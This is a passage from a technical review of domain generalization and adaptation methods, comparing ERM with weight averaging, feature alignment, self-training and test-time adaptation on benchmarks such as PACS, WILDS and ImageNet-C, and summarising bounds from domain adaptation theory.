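Teterwak and colleagues removed these changes one at a time. Without weight averaging, average accuracy fell by 3.0 points, close to the 2.7 points that Cha and colleagues found in a separate experiment. (The paper gives PACS accuracy in this test as 72.3%, but its reported average is correct only if that figure is 82.3%.) The stronger initial weights contributed 1.3 points and the extra training data 1.2. Each of the other changes contributed 0.6 or less.

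ERM++ leads the table only because of its initial weights. With the usual weights, it scores slightly below DiWA and MIRO with SWAD, but still 3.4 points above ERM. Teterwak and colleagues chose the stronger weights by comparing the accuracy of four pretrained networks on the target domains, which makes the final score a little optimistic. The choice made a large difference, since starting from a network that was more accurate on ImageNet than the chosen one gave an average of 62.3%, about 6 points lower.

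DiWA's gain requires a lot of computation. Teterwak and colleagues estimate that DiWA needs 15 times as much training computation as a shorter version of ERM++, which averaged 68.4%, compared with DiWA's 68.0%.

### Domain generalization or better standard training?

SWAD and ERM++ use domain labels only to draw equal numbers of examples from each source domain. SWAD also works without domain labels. When Cha and colleagues used it to train on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.0% on the ordinary test images and from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R's drawings and other renditions.

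Using the domain labels more fully has added little. Aligning features across domains with CORAL raises SWAD's average by 0.4 points. Teterwak and colleagues trained a separate specialist network for each source domain, starting from a shared network, then averaged the specialists' weights. This beat ERM by about 2 points but did about 2 points worse than averaging the weights of a single network trained on all the domains. They suggest that each domain may have had too little data for its specialist.

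These results support describing the methods as improved standard training. The other methods also add less to ERM++ than to plain ERM: MIRO adds 0.5 points instead of 1.7, and DiWA adds 0.4 instead of 3.8. On Napoli and Borin's new sets of smartphone recordings, however, ERM++'s lead over ERM was not significant.

The training recipe seems to matter more for large pretrained networks. With a vision transformer, Teterwak and colleagues report average accuracies of 61.1% for ERM, 73.7% for MIRO and 78.6% for ERM++. ERM does worse with this network than with the smaller ResNet-50, which suggests that plain fine-tuning damages useful pretrained features. Part of ERM++'s lead comes from DINOv2 pretraining, since ERM++ averages 76.9% when it starts from CLIP instead.

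### When the right answer depends on the domain

Most domain generalization methods use domain labels during training but then predict from the input alone, so they must give the same answer to the same input in every domain. That is a disadvantage if, for example, two reviewers both write "good" but one gives five stars and the other gives three.

Zhu and colleagues call this situation posterior drift. They compare the best classifier that sees only an input $x$ with the best one that also receives a description $m$ of the domain:

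$$f_{\text{pool}}(x)=\arg\max_k P(Y=k\mid x), \qquad f_{\text{info}}(x,m)=\arg\max_k P(Y=k\mid x,m)$$

Suppose two groups of equal size judge the same kind of sentence, and 80% of the first group call it positive but only 30% of the second do. Overall, 55% call it positive, so the pooled classifier answers "positive" and is wrong 45% of the time. The informed classifier answers "positive" for the first group and "negative" for the second, and is wrong 25% of the time.

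Zhu and colleagues prove that this gain is at most the probability that the two classifiers disagree. They also prove that it is at least that probability with each disagreement weighted by the informed classifier's margin, which is the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely labels. In the example, the classifiers disagree on half the cases, and the margin in those cases is 70% − 30% = 40 points. The lower bound is therefore 20 points, which equals the gain.

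If the best answer to each input is the same in every domain, knowing the domain does not improve the best possible prediction, however much the inputs change. PACS comes close to this case, because a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog have the same label. A description of the domain can still help a limited model use its features better, but Zhu and colleagues prove that this benefit disappears as models become flexible enough.

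They tested the idea by adding the description to the model's input and training with the ordinary ERM objective. Brackets show error bars that exceed 0.0.

| Task and model | Description of the domain | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence, BERT | Annotator's age, region and similar facts | 49.1 (0.4) | 90.5 (0.2) |
| Star rating of an Amazon review, Nomic Embed | 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2 (1.1) | 73.4 (0.1) |
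| PACS, small DINOv3 | Name of the style | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| PACS, large DINOv3 | Name of the style | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| PACS, small CLIP | Name of the style | 95.0 | 95.4 |
| PACS, large CLIP | Name of the style | 98.6 | 98.6 |

IRM, CORAL and Group DRO did no better than pooled ERM on the sentiment task. The gain of 41.4 points is so large that it needs confirmation on other data. It would also be weaker evidence about new annotators if some annotators in the test set had labelled training sentences, because a detailed profile might then identify a person whose habits the model had already learned. D3G, which uses the same profiles to weight a set of domain-specific classifiers, reached only 54.2%.

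The Amazon gain of 1.2 points is barely larger than the error bar on the pooled result. The Amazon experiment also uses unlabelled reviews from the target reviewer, which strict domain generalization does not allow. On PACS, the gain disappears with the large CLIP network, as the theory predicts, although that network had little room to improve.

Domain labels can also help when they identify groups that the test measures separately, as they did for Group DRO on CivilComments, or when target data guides the choice of settings, as it did for IRM on Colored MNIST.

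### When many labels are wrong

Wrong labels can make ERM rely more on spurious features. In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the final label in 85% of the pooled source data. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, shape agrees with the final label in a share $1-\eta$. When the two cues disagree, colour is right in a share

$$\frac{0.85\,\eta}{0.85\,\eta+0.15\,(1-\eta)}$$

of cases. With no wrong labels, this is zero, and the best predictor ignores colour. With 10% wrong labels it is 39%, so the best answer still follows shape. Above 15%, it exceeds one half, and ERM does better on the source domains by following colour. Memorizing wrong labels can do further harm on new domains, as Sanyal and colleagues found.

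A specialized method could help by making the model rely less on colour or fit fewer of the wrong labels. On PACS with randomly flipped labels, most methods designed for noisy labels beat ERM, but ERM++ did too, so the support for this explanation is only partial. The gain may be different on real labelling mistakes, because people tend to confuse classes that look alike.

### What copied baselines can show

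Many papers compare a new method with scores copied from earlier papers. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports 73.5% on OfficeHome for its method, DCCL, and 67.6% for standard training (ERM). DCCL pulls together the features of images with the same label and ties the network to its pretrained features. Wei, Chen and colleagues write in the main text that all methods used the same augmentation, but in an appendix they write that baseline results come from the original papers where available, and that DCCL uses stronger colour changes than earlier work.

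About half of the 5.9-point lead comes from weight averaging. With all of DCCL's own components switched off, accuracy is 70.6%, and the scores on the four target domains are identical to SWAD's published ones. Adding only the two components that tie the network to its pretrained features raises accuracy to 73.1%. Removing the stronger augmentation from the full method lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. The closest competitor in the comparison, MIRO, is listed at 72.4%, which is the published score for MIRO combined with SWAD, so DCCL leads a similar combination by 1.1 points.

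DCCL's advantage is clearest when labels are scarce. When Wei and colleagues trained with only 5% of the OfficeHome labels, ERM scored 41.2%, SWAD 46.4%, MIRO 53.2% and DCCL 57.5%. Preserving what the network learned in pretraining seems to help much more with so few labels than with the full dataset.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* proposes RC-ALIGN, which holds out source domains in turn and aligns the features of each class across domains. It averages 73.0% on four datasets, compared with 68.9% for ERM and 72.0% for SWAD. According to one appendix, every method, including the baselines, was tuned by random search. But according to their caption, the detailed PACS results come from the original papers, and ERM's 85.5% is DomainBed's published score. The test of RC-ALIGN's components on VLCS also uses DomainBed's 77.5% for ERM as its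 starting point, so even that test doesn't isolate the effect of the first component.

The same paper reports larger gains when the mix of classes differs sharply between domains. RC-ALIGN averages 81.7% on five such datasets, compared with 77.6% for ERM. The baseline results are again copied from earlier work. ERM scores 97.1% on this version of PACS, so the test styles probably also appear in training. That would make this version a test of subpopulation shift. On TerraIncognita, RC-ALIGN gains 8.6 points, but retraining the last layer on balanced classes gains 6.3.

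Copied figures can show that one complete recipe scored higher than another on the same dataset, but not how much the new algorithm contributed. They can also make the new method's lead look smaller. On PACS, the copied ERM score of 85.5% is 1.3 points higher than the score Cha and colleagues got when they reran ERM.

To isolate an algorithm's effect, researchers need to compare it with standard training (ERM) in the same code, with the same number of tuning trials and nothing changed except the new component. For example, *SelfReg* left weight averaging out of its DomainBed comparison.

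The table lists the main conditions under which a method has beaten ERM, and two cases in which domain information added little. Gains are in percentage points but come from different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

| Condition | Method | Evidence | Gain over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 | SWAD | Cha and colleagues, five datasets, ERM rerun | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 | MIRO | Teterwak and colleagues, figures from separate papers | 1.7 |
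| Fine-tuning a pretrained ResNet-50 | ERM++ | Teterwak and colleagues, figures from separate papers | 3.4, or 4.7 with stronger initial weights |
| Weight averaging already in use | CORAL added to SWAD | Cha and colleagues, five datasets | 0.4 over SWAD |
| Only 5% of source labels available | MIRO, DCCL | Wei and colleagues, OfficeHome | 12.0 and 16.3 |
| Right label depends on the domain, description available | ERM with the description | Zhu and colleagues, sentiment and Amazon | 41.4 and 1.2 |
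| Same right label everywhere, description available | ERM with the description | Zhu and colleagues, PACS | 0.0 to 1.6 |
| A quarter of the labels wrong | Method for noisy labels | PACS with random label errors | About 7 |
| Rare groups with known labels | Group DRO | CivilComments, worst group | 14.0 |
| Several kinds of input | MOOSA | Motor faults | 8.3 |
| Misleading cue, settings chosen with target data | IRM | Reversed domain of Colored MNIST | About 30 |

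## Does unlabelled data from the target domain help?

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector may have no labelled slides of its own, but it usually has plenty of unlabelled ones. Domain adaptation uses them during training, and test-time adaptation uses them after training. Both can improve greatly on standard training (ERM), but domain adaptation did not on most of the realistic datasets in WILDS. Both also depend on settings that are hard to choose without target labels.

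### What unlabelled data can reveal

Unlabelled images show how the inputs have changed, but not always how their relation to the labels has changed. In the pooled source domains of Colored MNIST, colour and shape point to the same label in 67.5% of images. In the reversed domain they do so in only 30%, and a developer could notice this drop without labels. But the figure would also be 30% if colour were still right 85% of the time and shape had fallen from 75% to about 21%. The developer would need to rely on shape in the first case and colour in the second, but can't tell from unlabelled images which case applies, so every method adds an assumption.

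Feature alignment, as in CORAL and domain-adversarial training (DANN), assumes that source and target features should have the same distribution.

Self-training assumes that the model's own predictions on the target are mostly right. The model labels each unlabelled example $u_j$ with its most likely class and then trains on that label as if it were real:

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde u_j),\,\hat y_j\big), \qquad \hat y_j=\arg\max_c\, p_\theta(c\mid u_j)$$

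Here $\tilde u_j$ can be a heavily altered copy of $u_j$, so that the model learns to make the same prediction for both. If a fifth of the predicted labels are wrong, the model trains on those errors too.

In further pretraining, the network first learns from the unlabelled data through an artificial task, such as filling in hidden words, and then trains on the labelled source data. This assumes that features useful for the artificial task are also useful for the real one.

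### WILDS with unlabelled data

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. They left out code completion, where the data always come with labels, and the cell images, where unlabelled data are rarely available. The methods trained on unlabelled data from the target domains for six of the eight datasets. iWildCam and CivilComments have no such data, so the methods used unlabelled data from other sources, such as 3,215 additional cameras for iWildCam.

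The comparison covers CORAL, DANN, three self-training methods and two kinds of pretraining. Of the self-training methods, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update the predicted labels in every batch, and FixMatch also uses altered copies of the images. Noisy Student trains a teacher model to completion, uses it to label the unlabelled data, trains a student model on those labels, and repeats the process. The pretraining methods are SwAV, which groups similar images into clusters, and masked language modelling for text.

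The table gives results on new domains, using the WILDS measures.

| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| FMoW | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| PovertyMap | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
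| GlobalWheat | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

ERM is ahead in 30 of the 35 comparisons, although it uses no unlabelled data. Noisy Student and SwAV each beat it on both FMoW and Camelyon17, which accounts for four of the five exceptions. The fifth is a 0.3-point lead over ERM on CivilComments, well within the variation between runs. ERM scores 10.6 points higher there than in the original WILDS comparison, probably in large part because it now balances the classes.

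On Camelyon17, augmentation accounts for much of the apparent gain over plain ERM. It raised ERM's accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0%, and every other method used it too. SwAV's 91.4% is therefore 20.6 points above plain ERM but only 9.4 above ERM with the same augmentation. CORAL is 7.1 points above plain ERM but 4.1 below ERM with augmentation.

In domain generalization, CORAL can only align the training hospitals with each other, which might explain why it helps so little. Here it also had images from the test hospital and still did not beat ERM. Scores vary by about 7 points between runs, so CORAL may not be worse than ERM either.

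Faulty code probably doesn't explain the weak results, because the same methods did well when Sagawa and colleagues ran them on a standard test, adapting from photographs to sketches in DomainNet. All of them except CORAL beat ERM. FixMatch did very well there but poorly on WILDS. They suggest that FixMatch may be hurt by updating its predicted labels in every batch, since Noisy Student updates them much less often and did better.

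True labels for the same images would help far more. On FMoW, ERM scored 58.7% when it was also trained on the "unlabelled" images with their real labels, 23.9 points above ordinary ERM. Noisy Student gained 3.0 points from those images without labels. On iWildCam, the labels added 11.8 points, and no method gained anything from the images without them.

### Choosing settings without target labels

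Sagawa and colleagues chose settings using labelled data from other new domains, which developers often lack. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined how other researchers had chosen settings. Of 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 had official code, and the code for 30 of those selected models using the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using a label-free criterion, but the code for five of them used target labels.

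Musgrave and colleagues then reran algorithms from 20 papers on 19 pairs of source and target domains, with 100 random settings for each algorithm on each pair. They first used target labels to select models, as most of the published code did. The table compares the best methods' lead over two baselines with the lead reported in papers from 2021. Each figure is for the pair with the largest lead, so typical gains are smaller.

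| Dataset | Baseline | Lead in published papers | Lead in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 | Training on the source only | 26.5 | 16.4 |
| Office31 | DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| OfficeHome | Training on the source only | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| OfficeHome | DANN | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Adaptation still helped with this kind of selection. On OfficeHome, the unadapted network averaged 62.6%, CORAL 63.2%, DANN 65.7% and the best method, MCC, 69.8%. Seven of the 29 variants did worse than no adaptation. With MNIST as the source and an altered version of it as the target, the unadapted network scored 57.7% and one variant of DANN reached 95.9%. MCC scored only 63.1% on that pair, so the best method on one task can miss most of the possible gain on another.

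Much of the benefit disappeared when Musgrave and colleagues chose the algorithm and its settings without target labels. One criterion, information maximization, scores a model by its predictions $p_i$ on $N$ target images:

$$\mathrm{IM} = H\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N H(p_i)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. The score therefore favours models that are confident about each image and predict all classes about equally often. Across 11 pairs, the models it selected averaged 68.7%, even after models that did badly on source data were removed. The best available models averaged 82.6%, and the unadapted networks 71.5%. The 71.5% comes from separate runs and slightly different images, but adaptation with label-free selection was clearly no better on average than not adapting the network.

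Another criterion, which looks for tight clusters of features, chose a model no better than guessing for each of the 11 pairs. A network that maps every image to the same point scores highly on this criterion.

The loss is smaller if a developer has already chosen an algorithm and only needs to choose its settings. With information maximization, the average loss was then between 1.2 and 10.5 points, depending on the algorithm. Musgrave and colleagues point out that time spent on an unreliable criterion might be better spent labelling target data.

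### Adjusting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation usually processes the test data in batches. The simplest version updates normalization statistics. Many image networks rescale each feature $h$ as

$$\hat h = \gamma\,\frac{h-m}{s}+\beta$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. In ordinary use, $m$ and $s$ come from the source data. The update replaces them with the values for the current test batch. If a new scanner raises a feature by the same amount in every image, subtracting the new mean removes the change.

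This goes wrong when the mean has moved because the mix of classes has changed. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, analyse a model with one feature and two classes. Suppose the feature averages −2 for healthy tissue and +2 for tumours, with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier says "tumour" above zero. The target's mean is −1.6, and the update moves the threshold there. The effect depends on why the mean changed:

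| Reason for the new mean | Error with the old threshold | Error with the threshold at −1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every value is 1.6 lower, classes equally common | 17% | 2% |
| Values unchanged, 90% of the tissue is healthy | 2% | 31% |

In the second case, tumours have become rarer, so the best threshold is slightly above zero and the update moves it the wrong way. Jhawar and Wang prove that this happens whenever only the class proportions change. The update can also do harm when the shift is small, because the mean of a batch is uncertain. For a batch of $n$ examples, recentring helps only if the shift exceeds roughly $\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}/\sqrt n$, where $\pm\mu$ are the class means and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. In this example, that is about 0.28 for a batch of 64.

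*Tent* (2020) goes further and also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the predictions more confident. For a batch of $B$ examples, it takes a step to lower the mean entropy of the predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{Tent}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_c p_\theta(c\mid x_i)\log p_\theta(c\mid x_i)$$

The formula contains no labels, so a confident mistake is as good as a confident correct answer. With two classes, let the model's score be $z$ and the probability of a tumour $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the entropy is

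$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

so each step raises a positive score and lowers a negative one, whatever the truth.

A model gives two images of healthy tissue tumour probabilities of 80%, which is wrong, and 45%, which is on the correct side of 50%. If the only adjustable parameter is a constant added to both log-odds scores, minimizing entropy produces an upward push on the constant of 1.39 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.22 from the first image. The second image produces a downward push of only 0.05, because its score is close to zero. After three steps of size 1, the probabilities are 84% and 52%. Mean entropy has fallen from 0.59 to 0.56, but the model now misclassifies both images. If this continues, every image can end up in the same class, where entropy is lowest.

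### Which shifts improve and which get worse

Test-time adaptation does best on image corruptions such as noise and blur. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested one network on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Tent raised mean accuracy by 13.3 points, and updating the normalization statistics alone raised it by 12.2, so minimizing entropy added about one point. At the highest corruption strength, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method they tested lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The ten classes are equally common in this dataset, so the experiment did not test changes in class proportions.

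Results vary much more on WILDS datasets. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) compares several methods, with settings chosen using test labels. T3A keeps the network fixed and adjusts only the class prototypes it compares features with. SHOT combines information maximization with self-training, and TACT is the paper's own method.

| Dataset | No adaptation | Tent | T3A | SHOT | TACT |
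|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 70.0 | 80.3 | 70.2 |
| CivilComments | 55.4 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 13.9 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 41.8 | 42.1 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

Tent's unchanged scores on the first two datasets suggest that the search found no useful setting and selected one that hardly alters the model. SHOT gains 18 points on Camelyon17 and loses 41 on CivilComments. Class proportions may explain the contrast, since SHOT's information maximization pushes the model to predict all classes equally often. That suits Camelyon17, where half the patches contain tumour tissue, but not CivilComments, where toxic comments are much rarer than harmless ones. TACT improves scores on all four datasets, though someone without test labels might not find the settings that produced those gains.

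Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, a benchmark with several types of shift. No method could handle every common type, even under its best conditions.

The order of the data also matters, because errors can build up when a model keeps adapting. *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports results for a vision transformer tested on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another. Tent reduced the error on the first corruption from 66.0% to 58.6%, but its error was above 99% from the sixth onwards. Its average error was 87.1%, compared with 60.2% for the unadapted model. Two methods with safeguards, SAR and ETA, averaged about 49%. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse in a stream of 256 batches, but they used a different network and different data.

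### Dependence on tuning

The results also depend heavily on the settings, and Zhao and colleagues found that good settings are very difficult to choose. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that the learning rate and the number of passes through the data were crucial for every model and method it studied. It also reports that well-tuned simple baselines could match sophisticated methods, much as ERM did in DomainBed.

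Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested ways of choosing settings without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most scenarios, but only approaches with some supervision, either a few labelled test examples or the pretraining data, were consistently good. The only adaptation method robust to the choice of settings returned the model to its original state at every step, which also stops errors from building up. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025), on outlining structures in medical images, reports that entropy and similar substitutes for accuracy fluctuate so much under shift that performance becomes unstable across medical centres.

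Better selection rules may not be enough, because the best option can depend on information they don't use. Jhawar and Wang compared deployments containing the same images in a different order, and found that the best of five options, including no adaptation, could change with the order. A rule that uses only overall statistics picks the same option for both orders, so when the best option changes, the rule must be wrong for one of them. Jhawar and Wang prove that if a selection rule cannot distinguish two equally likely situations with different best options, it will be wrong at least half the time.

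Speed is another limit. *MIRA* (2026) reports an experiment in which Tent's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 42.7% to 39.0% when images arrived at a constant rate, because Tent could not adapt to every batch in time.

Test-time adaptation also needs a good starting model. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) added random noise to a model's weights before adapting it, and weaker starting models usually ended with lower accuracy. A hospital that can label even a few slides can use them to check whether adaptation helps. Koh and colleagues' experiment on Camelyon17 suggests that training on one labelled slide may bring a large gain by itself.

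## What does theory say about unseen domains?

Without an assumption about how the target relates to the source domains, no algorithm can guarantee better results than guessing. Theorists have mainly assumed either that the target resembles the sources in a specified way or that all domains are random draws from one population. Under the second assumption, the number of source domains limits what any algorithm can learn.

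### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose that at every source hospital, tumour tissue is dark and crowded with cells, while healthy tissue is pale and sparse. At the target hospital, half the patches are dark but sparse, and the other half are pale but crowded. The training data fit two different worlds:

| Patch at the target hospital | World A: darkness marks a tumour | World B: crowding marks a tumour |
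|---|---|---|
| Dark and sparse | Tumour | Healthy |
| Pale and crowded | Healthy | Tumour |

An algorithm receives the same training data in both worlds, so it produces the same predictor $f$. On every target patch, $f$ is right in one world and wrong in the other:

$$\mathrm{err}_A(f) + \mathrm{err}_B(f) = 1$$

The error is therefore 50% or more in at least one world. The same limit applies to the average error of an algorithm that makes random choices. Unlabelled target images don't help, because they are identical in both worlds. More source hospitals with the same pattern don't help either. If the worlds disagree on only 20% of the target patches, the two errors add up to at least 20%, so at least one of them is 10% or more.

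This is a no-free-lunch argument. Some algorithms can still work better than others in practice, because the two worlds need not be equally likely. A pathologist who knows that laboratories stain tissue differently has good reason to expect world B, and colour augmentation builds that knowledge into training. The same augmentation would hurt performance in world A.

### A bound on the target error

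The best-known positive result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For every rule $h$ in a class $H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, they prove that

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates on the source and the target. The divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how much the inputs have changed, counting only changes that matter to the class. It looks for the two rules whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains:

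$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\Big|$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single rule in the class can achieve on the two domains, and $h^*$ is the rule that achieves it. If $\lambda$ is large, no rule in the class works well on both.

The proof has three steps:

1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target.
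2. That rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus half the divergence.
3. Their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the source error of $h$ plus the source error of $h^*$.

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ together make $\lambda$.

In a Colored MNIST example, the source is the pooled ordinary domains, the target is the reversed domain, and the class contains the colour rule, the shape rule and their opposites. The colour and shape rules disagree on 32.5% of source images and 70% of target images, so half the divergence is 37.5 points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, 25% in each domain, so $\lambda$ is 50%. The table gives these terms as percentages, both for this case and for features that keep only one of the cues.

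| Features kept | Rule | Source error | Half the divergence | λ | Bound | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Colour | 15 | 37.5 | 50 | 102.5 | 90 |
| Both | Shape | 25 | 37.5 | 50 | 112.5 | 25 |
| Colour only | Colour | 15 | 0 | 95 | 110 | 90 |
| Shape only | Shape | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |

With both features available, the divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every rule, so the bound is lowest for the rule with the lowest source error. ERM picks that rule, which is the wrong one here. Changing the features can reduce the divergence, which is the idea behind domain-adversarial training, but the divergence is zero both for colour alone and for shape alone. A developer who minimized the sum of source error and divergence, the two terms that need no target labels, would choose colour, with a total of 15% against 25% for shape. The developer could detect the mistake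 only from $\lambda$, which nobody can compute without target labels.

Estimating the divergence also takes a lot of data. With $m'$ unlabelled examples from each domain, Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for sampling error that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}$$

The number $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With 10,000 examples per domain, $\delta$ = 5% and a VC dimension of 10, the allowance is already 57 points, and neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

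Labelled target data reduces the influence of $d_{H\Delta H}$ and $\lambda$. If training minimizes a weighted error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target and $1-\alpha$ on the source, the weighted error differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}+\lambda)$. Giving the target half the weight therefore halves the maximum difference compared with training on source data alone, although a small target sample makes the weighted error harder to estimate.

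### When similarity is not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, without target labels, no algorithm can avoid the divergence and $\lambda$ terms in general. The paper considers three assumptions: the inputs have a small divergence, some rule in the class has low error on both domains, and each input has the same label probabilities in both (covariate shift). If either of the first two is missing, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under the remaining two.

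One of their examples uses points on a line and rules that label everything below some threshold 1 and everything else 0. Source and target points alternate along the line, with every source point labeled 0 and every target point labeled 1. No point occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially. With 500 points in each domain, no interval can contain more than one extra point from either domain, so the shares of source and target points that fall in it differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. Each domain has a threshold that labels it perfectly, but any threshold that is right on every source point is wrong on at least 499 of the 500 target points.

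The inputs look almost identical here, and the task is impossible only because there is no good joint rule. Feature alignment can make the inputs look similar, but it cannot ensure that such a rule exists. The paper also examines reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. It constructs pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly helps on one task and severely hurts on the other.

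Stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require a great deal of data. Ben-David and Urner report in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even if a rule from a small class labels the target perfectly. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, so unlabelled target data provably helps there.

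### Does the bound explain ERM's accuracy?

A bound can be correct and still fail to predict which models will do well. In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this on about 12,000 networks trained with ERM on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS. They used 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of source domains and estimated the bound's terms from each network's features.

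The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, while $\lambda$ was generally small. A single classifier could therefore use these features to do well on both domains, even though the features also made the domains easy to tell apart. Suppose one feature separates photographs from sketches and another separates cats from dogs. The divergence is at its maximum, but a classifier that uses only the second feature is accurate on both styles.

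Vedantam and colleagues also measured how well each quantity ranked the networks by target error.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with target error |
|---|---|
| Source error + divergence | 0.14 |
| Source error + divergence + λ | 0.50 |
| Source error alone | 0.71 |
| Entropy of predictions on target images | 0.73 |

Adding the divergence to the source error makes the ranking much worse. Including $\lambda$ reverses part of this decline but requires target labels. The first two rows use the version of the divergence that handles several source domains. The other versions did no better than 0.15 without $\lambda$.

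Source error does better here than in the experiments of Arpit and colleagues, probably because the random settings produced both good and bad networks, and such a mix is easier to rank. Entropy leads only because of Rotated MNIST, where it scores 0.85 against 0.74 for source error. On VLCS and PACS, source error ranks the networks better.

These results weaken the case for reducing the divergence to improve accuracy, because many ERM networks did well on new domains without a small divergence. The theorem still holds, since an upper bound can be both loose and true.

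### Domains as a random sample

A different approach treats domains as random draws from a population, rather than comparing one source with one target. Source and target hospitals, for example, are random draws from all hospitals, just as training and test images are random draws in ordinary learning. The goal is a low average error over the population.

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, derive a guarantee for ERM in this setting. With $n$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, ERM's expected error exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most an amount of order

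$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

for typical classes of model. The first term covers overfitting to the sampled examples, and the second covers overfitting to the sampled domains. With three domains of 10,000 images each, and ignoring constants, the terms are 0.006 and 0.58. Doubling the number of images per domain leaves the second term unchanged, while doubling the number of domains reduces it to 0.41. ERM therefore approaches the best available model as domains accumulate, but extra images from the same few domains soon stop helping.

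They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every algorithm under covariate shift. The proof combines two extreme cases. In the first, there is only one domain, so the task is ordinary learning from $mn$ examples. In the second, each domain contains a single example repeated $m$ times, so the learner effectively has only $n$ examples. No algorithm can avoid the $1/\sqrt n$ term in the second case, however it uses the domain labels.

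Gouk and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform ERM, but their result concerns the rate of improvement on the hardest problems. A method with half of ERM's excess error would improve at the same rate and still clearly beat it on a benchmark. They argue that the constants in their upper and lower bounds are fairly close, but real hospitals supply different slides rather than thousands of copies of one, so a real task may leave more room to improve on ERM.

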